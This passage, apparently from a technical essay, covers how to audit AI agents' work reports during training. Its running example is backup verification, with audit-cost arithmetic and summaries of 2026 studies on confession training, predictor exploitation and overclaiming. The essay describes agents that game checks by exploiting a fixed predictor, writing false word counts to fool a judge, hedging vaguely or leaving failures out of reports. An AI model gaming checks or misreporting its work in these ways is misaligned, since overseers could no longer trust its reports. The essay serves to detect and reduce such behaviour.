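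Fingerprints and signatures protect these records from later changes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a signed statement for each agent process that lists the model and tools and includes fingerprints of the logs. But a genuine record can support less than a reader assumes. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) sets out these limits for messages between organisations. For example, a signed receipt supports the claim that a message arrived, but not that the recipient's system acted on it. A signed log of a successful backup command has a similar limit.

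### Requiring citations

A designer can further reduce the searching by requiring the agent to cite evidence for each claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming software is complete or works name the record that supports the claim.

SAURON already uses a similar format for its own findings. Each finding gives the type of evidence and its exact location, such as the field that stores a savings goal. A program checks exact values, and a model that sees only the finding and the cited passage judges whether the passage supports the finding. Removing both checks cut SAURON's cost by 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03. Removing only the model's check lowered F1 by the same amount, so the benefit came from checking findings that required interpretation.

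If the evidence already exists, citing it adds very little to the cost of a run. Eight citations of 50 tokens each would add about $410 to the migration run at the earlier token price. The designer also has to give every log entry a stable identifier, but the checker no longer has to search for the evidence.

If an agent must cite evidence that doesn't exist yet, it has to produce that evidence. To cite a successful restore, it has to run one, so the $2 is spent during the rollout instead of the audit. If every agent did this, the training run would again need 1,024,000 restores, costing $2.05 million in total, while auditing 16% of the claims costs $328,000. Mandatory citations could therefore make this claim more expensive to check.

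Citations also need a reliable link to the records they name. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models saved logs from agents working in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their inputs with labels such as "in-3". In 28 of the 64 cases, identifying the cited record required a table linking labels to records.

Without the table, the correct response in those 28 cases was to say that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers happened to match the full record. A test that checked only whether answers were correct would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. With the table, the model gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels was right in all 64 cases, with and without the table. An environment should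 therefore use a program to resolve citations and use model calls only for questions of meaning.

A citation can lead to a real record and still not support the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line doesn't show whether the linter found mistakes. An agent could also cite a test run that passed and leave out a later one that failed. A program can catch this omission by checking that the cited run is the latest one on the delivered version.

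*ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates data studies, also limits which claims each kind of evidence can support. An analysis that finds an association can't support a causal claim unless the study meets further conditions. The system removes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations. The plan to credit only the measured effect of the missing index follows a similar rule.

### Rewarding a narrower claim

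The agent can also make a claim that its evidence already supports. "The backup command exited without an error" takes one log lookup, so checking it on every rollout costs about $102 instead of $2.05 million. Yang and colleagues suggest writing "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms" instead of giving an assurance that the program with the rebuilt plugin would start without hanging.

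A narrow claim leaves the user's main question open, so it should earn less than a confirmed working backup. Suppose the environment gives 0.4 points for reporting that the command succeeded and that nobody has tried a restore. The broader claim still earns 1 point, with a fine of 4 if an audit catches a false one. For an agent that is 50% sure its backup works, the audit rate needed to deter the broader claim falls from 32% to 24%:

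(1 − 0.4) / (0.5 × 5) = 0.24

This saves about $164,000 in restore tests. But an agent that knows its backup is broken could also make the narrow claim that the command succeeded, which would be true. If admitting the problem earned only 0.2, the agent would earn more by leaving it out. The admission should therefore earn at least as much as the narrow claim, although this reduces what the agent gains from making a backup that works.

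### Rewarding admissions separately

Admissions can also reduce the work of checking, because they point the checker to a specific problem. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that OpenAI developed to encourage admissions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward the main answer earned.

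The researchers argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn this second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more on the task. But if the judge accepts dishonest confessions half the time, honesty earns more on the confession as long as the judge accepts honest ones more often. A model that cheated can often convince the judge by showing how it cheated.

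In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths and used a judge that was poor at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, even when the real count was different. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The same judge scored the answers and the confessions, so the confessions improved without a better judge.

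The judge doesn't need a known correct answer, so designers can add confession training to ordinary environments. A newer version of the training generally made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, but confessions appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

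Barak and colleagues also report that models are less likely to confess when they are confused. An agent that wrongly believes its backup works has nothing to admit, so restore tests are still necessary. A model may also answer the confession's questions honestly but leave out problems nobody asked about.

Separate rewards create another problem when the main answer is a report. If the agent keeps its point for falsely claiming that the backup works, training still reinforces that claim. If confessing loses it the point, the agent has a reason not to confess. A designer could avoid this by using confessions only to estimate how often the main reports are false, and using random audits to determine the penalties.

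Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains the honest behaviour in an adapter, a separate set of weights that is switched off while the main model works, so the training can't change how the main model does its task.

### Testing part of the backup

Some failures show up without a full restore. The prices below assume a 720-gigabyte backup with 100 tables of equal size, the same disk speed and machine prices as earlier, and a format that lets a program read one table without reading the others. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file changes.

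| Check | Price | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the backup's contents | Under $0.001 | Missing tables | Damaged data or a lost encryption key |
| Compare the file's checksum with the original one | $0.10 | Damage after the agent wrote the file | Anything already wrong when the agent wrote it |
| Restore one random table | $0.02 | A lost key or an incompatible version | Damage in other tables or broken links between tables |
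| Restore everything and compare the data | $2 | Missing or damaged data anywhere | Failures that occur only under other conditions |

The checksum takes more work than restoring one table because the program has to read the whole file. It also suits this claim poorly, because the backup may be only minutes old, so the main risk is that it was bad from the start.

Restoring one table detects some backup failures more reliably than others. A lost key prevents every table from being restored, so trying any one of them reveals the problem. If only one table is damaged, restoring one at random has a 1% chance of finding it, while restoring ten costs $0.20 and has a 10% chance. The environment should choose the tables after the agent submits its report, or the agent could learn to back up only the tables likely to be checked.

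A small number of full restores can show whether the partial test is good enough. If a pilot finds 200 broken backups and 150 of them have lost keys, restoring one table would catch at least 75% of such failures. That share could fall during training if the agent learned to avoid losing keys but still damaged tables.

### Running checks in sequence

Cheap checks can also decide which backups need a full restore. If every claim gets a first check at price c₁, and a share s goes on to a second check at price c₂, then

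price per claim = c₁ + s × c₂

With c₁ = $0.01, c₂ = $2 and s = 5%, the price is $0.11, or about $113,000 for the run.

The savings depend on which claims go on to the more expensive check. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 backup claims are false. A program searches the log for warnings and flags 28 of the false claims and 22 true ones. Restoring those 50 backups brings the total cost to $110, or about $3.93 for each false claim caught. Restoring all 1,000 would cost $2,000 and catch all 40 false claims, at $50 each. The program misses the other 12 false claims, so those backups don't get a restore test.

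Testing 5% of claims is also too little when false claims are common. If 20% were false, at least three-quarters of the false ones would go untested. A designer could instead restore every backup that passes the first check, but if 75% pass, the cost rises to $1.51.

The cost per claim can also fall because the first check has stopped working. If the agent learns to avoid whatever the program flags, all 40 false claims pass, and the environment restores backups only for the 22 true claims that the program flags. The cost drops to about $0.05 per claim, but the environment catches no false claims. To guard against this, the environment can also restore a random sample of the backups that the program didn't flag. In the original example, sampling 16% of them brings the total cost to about $0.41 per claim, and the environment catches about 30 of the 40 false claims. Random audits alone cost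 $0.32 per claim and catch about six.

*SWE-VERIFIER* uses a sequence like this to choose a coding agent's actions. A small, 4-billion-parameter model scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the model scores them too, and the agent takes the best one.

On 500 software tasks, the main version made these comparisons at 3.43% of steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the unchecked agent's total cost. With a second agent model, the share rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. Checking every step with the agent's own model more than tripled the cost. The cost figures exclude the small model's calls, so the real savings are smaller. Results also varied by roughly a percentage point between repeated runs, so the gains in solved tasks are less certain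 than the savings.

More checking sometimes made the results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, one trained version solved 72.28% when it compared alternative actions at 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when it compared them at every step. The actions in the training data were clearly different from each other, but the agent's own alternatives were often similar, which may have made them harder to rank.

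The share of tasks solved on this subset also rose, from 71.95% to 73.27%, when the small model was used only to decide when to check and the agent's larger model was used to choose between actions. The total cost rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.29 times the baseline. These experiments tested checks on actions before the agent took them. They therefore support the general design of a cheap check followed by a more expensive one, but don't provide error rates for claims in reports.

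### Training a predictor on expensive verdicts

A designer can use the results of many expensive checks to train a cheaper one. *SWE-VERIFIER* trained a small model on about 30,000 scored actions. The researchers first ran each action to see its effect, then had a much stronger model score it.

Yao and colleagues used 52.7% fewer training tokens by scoring coding attempts early with a predictor built from earlier test results. For each task, a strong model compared past attempts that passed with those that failed, then wrote weighted scoring criteria. The researchers kept new criteria only if they improved the predictions. During training, each attempt stopped after 40 turns.

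Adjusting the weights raised the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two past attempts from 66.41% to 72.88%. During training, its choice matched the final test results on only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but Yao and colleagues note that the agent's attempts also became less similar to those used to write the criteria.

The trained agent still did slightly better than one trained on complete attempts and final test results. Part of the reason may be that in 34.3% of groups, every attempt got the same test result, so those groups provided no training signal. The predictor set aside only 9.9% of groups. The reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs, so the small advantage may not appear if the training is repeated.

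A larger risk is that the agent will learn to exploit the predictor. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. The reward came from a simple predictor that used surface features of the code and was fitted to the test results of 1,600 programs. They kept the predictor fixed in one training run and refitted it every 25 steps in two others, using new verdicts on 10% of recent programs. The verdicts came from real tests in one of these two runs and from a judge model in the other.

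| Source of the reward | Predicted score at the end | Actual test score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that never changed | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Predictor refitted with a judge model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Predictor refitted with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the unchanged predictor, the actual score peaked at 0.617 and then collapsed, while the predicted score stayed high. The model ended up writing very short, useless programs. Refitting the predictor with real test results reached 86% of the final score that full testing achieved, using about a tenth as many test runs. Each result comes from one training run of a small model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the collapse is large enough to make an unchanged predictor a poor choice.

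The predictor's average error on the tested programs wasn't a reliable sign of the problem, because it had almost no correlation with the gap between predicted and actual scores. In another experiment, correcting a judge's average error made it overestimate the worst programs even more. A designer therefore has to check the claims that a predictor rates highly rather than rely on its average accuracy.

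It is less clear which claims to use for refitting. In artificial programming tasks, testing the programs that the predictor rated highest was about ten times as efficient as testing random ones. Reddy M and Karmakar didn't find this advantage with real Python code.

For the backup claim, a predictor could use the file's size, the time the backup took and any warnings in the log. It couldn't detect a fault that left no trace in that information. Restoring 10% of the backups to keep the predictor up to date would cost about $205,000. These restores could also count as audits if the environment chose the backups at random.

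The claim that the design is easy to maintain would remain expensive to check. Expert reviews of 10% of the designs would cost about $2.05 million. Reviewing 1% would cost about $205,000, but the training experiment tried only a 10% share, and it used test results, which were far less open to dispute than an expert's opinion of a design.

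## Measuring whether false claims move to where no one checks

The plan for the migration run penalizes false claims about the backup and the other services, and when a claim that is easier to check fails its check, the plan withholds credit. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the design, sentences that fit none of the eight types, or what the report leaves out. If false claims about backups become rarer during training, the designer must still find out whether the agent became more accurate or found another way to mislead its readers.

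Suppose the agent's backup is broken, and the agent has learned that it can lose 4 points for claiming the backup works. It can write that "customer data is safe", which the program that splits reports may not recognise as a backup claim. It can write that "a backup is in place", which is true even if nobody can restore it. It can leave the backup out of the report. It can also add "this may need further verification" to every sentence, including those it has confirmed, so that nothing in the report is definite enough to be false.

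What the agent learns depends partly on how many points each of these gets. An admission gets 0.2 points and a vague sentence gets none, so the plan gives the agent no direct reason to be vague. It would have a reason if a judge model also read the report and gave credit for sounding helpful. Training can also affect claims that the reward doesn't cover, because the same model writes the whole report. Penalizing false claims about backups might make the agent more careful in general, or only about backups.

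### Inventing details and avoiding questions

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared mild and severe audit fines. They also trained models without audits, using two reward models that couldn't check facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific claims, and the other to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

The researchers then asked each trained model 300 factual questions and roughly 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies. One question was about the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", a name built from random syllables. An honest model would reply that it can't verify the act. A judge model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

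| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, rewarded for specifics | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, rewarded for specifics | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, rewarded for diligence | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, rewarded for diligence | 2% | 98% | 30% |

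Both models already invented details most of the time before training, which raised the rates by only 14 and 5 percentage points, to 97% and 100%. Training with the other reward model changed behaviour far more. Invented details fell by about 65 percentage points in both models, but the Llama model almost stopped answering questions. A designer who tracked only invented details might have called this training a success.

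In another test, the researchers suggested a wrong answer along with the question. Neither reward model scored answers that followed the suggestion much higher or lower than other answers, and training barely changed how often the models followed it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fault persists if the reward model fails to detect it, but becomes more common if the reward model favours it. If the same holds for work reports, false claims about the design should stay about as common as before training, unless part of the reward favours them.

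The models in both experiments had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and answered single chat questions, so they had no work to misreport. Neither reward model could check facts, so the experiments also can't show false claims moving from a checked type to an unchecked one. They do show that a flawed reward can lead a model to evade questions as readily as to make things up, so a designer has to measure both.

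### A sample that never affects the reward

A designer can look for these shifts by auditing a small random sample of reports and keeping the verdicts out of the reward. Similarly, Wang and colleagues scored 10% of the training answers with their reliable reward models and used those scores only for monitoring. The sampling has to continue throughout training, because problems can appear late. In one of their runs without audits, 7% of the gain in the flawed score was missing from the reliable score at step 50, and 39% was missing at step 600.

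The audits that set penalties can't measure this alone. If they select claims at random, they give a fair estimate of how often rewarded claims are false, but they don't cover unrewarded claims or reports that don't mention the backup. They can also share a weakness with the reward. Suppose the restore test counts rows without comparing their contents. The agent could learn to make backups with the right number of rows but damaged contents, and the audits would find fewer false claims. Claims in the reserved sample should get a more thorough check where one is available.

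The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, audit a sample of the starting model's reports, so that later rates have something to be compared with.
2. During each block of training, such as 100 steps, choose reports at random after the agent has submitted them.
3. Take a separate sample for each claim type, for claims that fit no type, and for reports that don't mention something the user needs to know.
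4. Audit these samples and keep the verdicts out of the reward, even when a claim is false.
5. For each type, record how often reports make the claim, how often the claim is false, and how often reports fail to mention a problem.

Leaving a few false claims unpunished has little effect on training, because a sample of 300 reports is about 0.3% of the 102,400 that a block of 100 steps produces.

All three rates are necessary because any one can improve while the reports get no more informative. Here are invented results for the backup claim, from 300 random reports early and 300 late in training. In each sample, 90 of the backups are broken.

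| What the report states | Early: reports | Early: broken backups | Late: reports | Late: broken backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 240 | 60 | 120 | 6 |
| Nothing definite | 40 | 10 | 160 | 64 |
| The backup is broken | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The share of backup claims that are false drops from 25% to 5%. But the agent still admits only 20 of the 90 failures, because silence or vague wording has replaced most of its false claims. Omissions rise from 11% to 71% of the broken backups. The reports are also less useful when the backup works, since 96 working backups now get no definite statement, up from 30.

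The environment can produce this table only if it restores backups that the agent never claimed were working. Counting how often each claim appears requires a model to split every report into claims, which costs about $1,000 for the whole run, assuming 1,000 tokens per report.

Experiments with simulated robots also show the value of separating false reports from missing ones. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 20 models attempt household tasks in a simulator and end each task with a report, which a program checked against the simulator's state. Two of the models each reached the required state in around 40% of 1,000 episodes. One both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but the other did so in only 17.4%.

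Some models failed mostly by making false reports, and others by running out of steps without reporting anything. These agents had no audit to avoid, so their silence isn't evidence of displacement. But a single score for successful reports would have combined these two failures, which need different remedies. It would also combine the explicit overclaims and silent omissions in OverclaimBench, which need different remedies too.

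### How many audits are enough?

Finding no false claims in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If a share f of claims are false and the check never misses one, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Audits with no false claims found | Upper bound on the false rate | Price at $2 per check | Price at $20 per check |
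|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $60 | $600 |
| 300 | About 1% | $600 | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | $6,000 | $60,000 |

For $600, a designer can therefore show that at most about 1% of backup claims are false, or that at most about 10% of design claims are. The 10% bound is too low, because expert reviewers miss some false claims. If they miss a share m, the bound has to be divided by 1 − m. For example, if reviewers catch 70% of false claims, 30 reviews that find none give a bound of about 14%.

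A clean sample also gives a looser bound on the false rate of each claim type than on the overall rate. If 300 audits are spread evenly over eight types, each type gets about 37, which is only enough to show that its false rate is below about 8%. False claims could be concentrated in one type while the overall rate stayed below 1%, so the procedure samples each type separately.

Detecting a change also takes a large sample. Suppose the false rate for the claim about other services doubles from 5% to 10% between two blocks. With 300 audits in each block, the expected count of false claims rises from 15 to 30. The difference typically varies by about 6 by chance, so the rise will usually be detectable. With 30 audits in each, the expected count rises from 1.5 to 3, which is too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

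For the migration run, 300 restore tests and 300 service searches in each of ten blocks would cost $12,000, and 30 expert reviews per block would add $6,000. The $18,000 total is less than 3% of the $673,000 for the planned checks. The designer would notice fairly small changes in how often the two claims that cost $2 each to check are false, but only large changes for the claim about the design.

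### Responding to a rise

Tracking many rates will produce some false alarms. Comparing three rates for each of eight claim types across nine pairs of consecutive blocks takes 216 tests. If each test wrongly signals a change 5% of the time, there would be about 11 false alarms during the run. Before changing the plan, the designer should confirm a rise with a new sample of 300 checks, which costs $600 at $2 each.

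If false claims about other services really have become more common, the environment can audit more claims about those services. Raising the audit rate from 16% to 32% for the second half of training would cost about $164,000. Taking that money from the restore tests could push the rate of those tests below the level that deters lying, so if there isn't enough money for both, the environment should stop rewarding one of the two kinds of claim.

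If the agent goes silent where it used to make admissions, developers can raise the reward for an admission or lower the reward for reports without one. If the agent switches to vague wording, the program that splits reports may need new examples. Needless hedging suggests that penalties are too high, or false alarms too common, for the agent to risk making a true claim.

Penalising the most visible symptom can make things worse. Wang and colleagues penalised long answers, which cut the average length to 152 tokens. Judges then preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the penalty. Using the lower of two reward models' scores also reduced that rate, to 61.4%, while the answers grew to 728 tokens. A designer who notices more hedging should therefore look for its cause before penalising cautious words.

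Each time the designer changes the plan in response to the reserved sample, that sample becomes less independent. After several rounds, the plan may suit the reserved checks better than the reports in general. Keeping one more sample unaudited until training ends avoids this, and costs another $600 for each claim type with a $2 check.

### Complaints from users

A developer might hope to learn the same things from complaints after release. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that 22.58% of complaints concerned misreporting. That is about 3,600 complaints, or roughly one for every six sessions.

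Complaint counts leave out false claims that nobody checked. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled. They drew these reports at random, one per session, from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. The two studies counted different things, but the gap between their results suggests that many false claims never lead to a complaint. If training moved false claims to subjects that users rarely check, complaints could fall without the reports becoming more accurate.

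These complaints became rarer overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them, which resembles displacement. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and claims of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure.

But a growing share doesn't mean misreporting became more frequent. If problems fall from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and misreporting's share of them rises from 20% to 25%, misreports still fall from 20 to 15. Most of the logs also don't record which model the developer used, and the researchers couldn't identify a cause for 48.17% of the misreporting episodes. The trend is consistent with their explanation, but the logs don't contain enough information to link it to how the models were trained.

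### Developers' own tests

Companies that train the models can test them before release and read far more of their transcripts than outsiders can. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

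Anthropic also used Claude to screen 886 sessions of everyday use of a nearly finished Mythos 5. In 16 cases, Mythos 5 claimed to have done or verified work that it hadn't, and in 41 it stated unverified guesses as fact. The guesses were more than twice as common as the false completion claims, so testing only completion claims isn't enough. Both counts probably leave out many subtler mistakes, because the screening looked for ones that a competent employee wouldn't make.

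Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes separate tests for misleading users, uncritically reporting flawed results, overconfidence and lazy investigation. Opus 5 did better than earlier Claude models on many measures in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, but Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, yet invented facts slightly more often. One possible explanation is that it declined fewer questions. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 could change to 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 declined. Test results should therefore include the questions a model declines as well as those it gets wrong.

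These tests can show that one model misreports its work more often than another, but not which part of training is responsible, because successive models differ in many ways. A fixed set of tests also covers only the kinds of false claim its designers thought of.

### When selection ignores the report

Some designers might leave reports out of the reward and hope that they improve along with the work. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested a version of this idea using Contexto, a game with a hidden target word. The game ranks each guess by its similarity to the target, which has rank 1. A language model proposed words and stated how likely each was to rank in the top 100. A search program kept the five best proposals from all rounds so far and prompted the model to vary them.

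The exact ranks let the researchers check nearly all of the 12,249 reports. The models greatly overestimated their chances:

| Model | Average stated chance of reaching the top 100 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral | 67.9% | 7.3% |

Gemma was the best of the three at giving higher confidence to better guesses, but its stated probabilities were the least accurate. So a report can help a reader choose between two proposals and still give badly wrong probabilities for both.

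Choosing proposals by rank improved the search, but the reports of the proposals that the program kept weren't detectably more accurate than the others, and their accuracy didn't carry over to the proposals derived from them. Selecting proposals at random gave the same result for reports, although the search went very differently. The explanations that accompanied the guesses also had little effect on later guesses. When Pan and colleagues replaced the explanations with unrelated text, filler or nothing in 754 replayed steps, they detected no change in the results.

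The search program changed which proposals the model saw but not the model itself, so it can't show how reinforcement learning on results alone would affect reports. There is reason to expect that such training would make them worse, because it discourages honest admissions, which appear only in failed attempts, and reinforces "The backup works" whenever the backup does work. The reports in the game were also predictions about guesses that nobody had scored yet, while a work report describes what the agent has already done.

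The designer could get more direct evidence from two training runs that start from the same model and differ only in their audits. Near the end of both runs, the designer could audit 300 claims about backups, 300 about other services and 300 about the design, along with reports that leave these subjects out. Checking the claims alone would cost $14,400, including $12,000 for expert reviews. If false backup claims were rarer in the audited run while false design claims or omissions were more common, the audits would probably be the cause, though the designer would need to repeat both runs to rule out chance.
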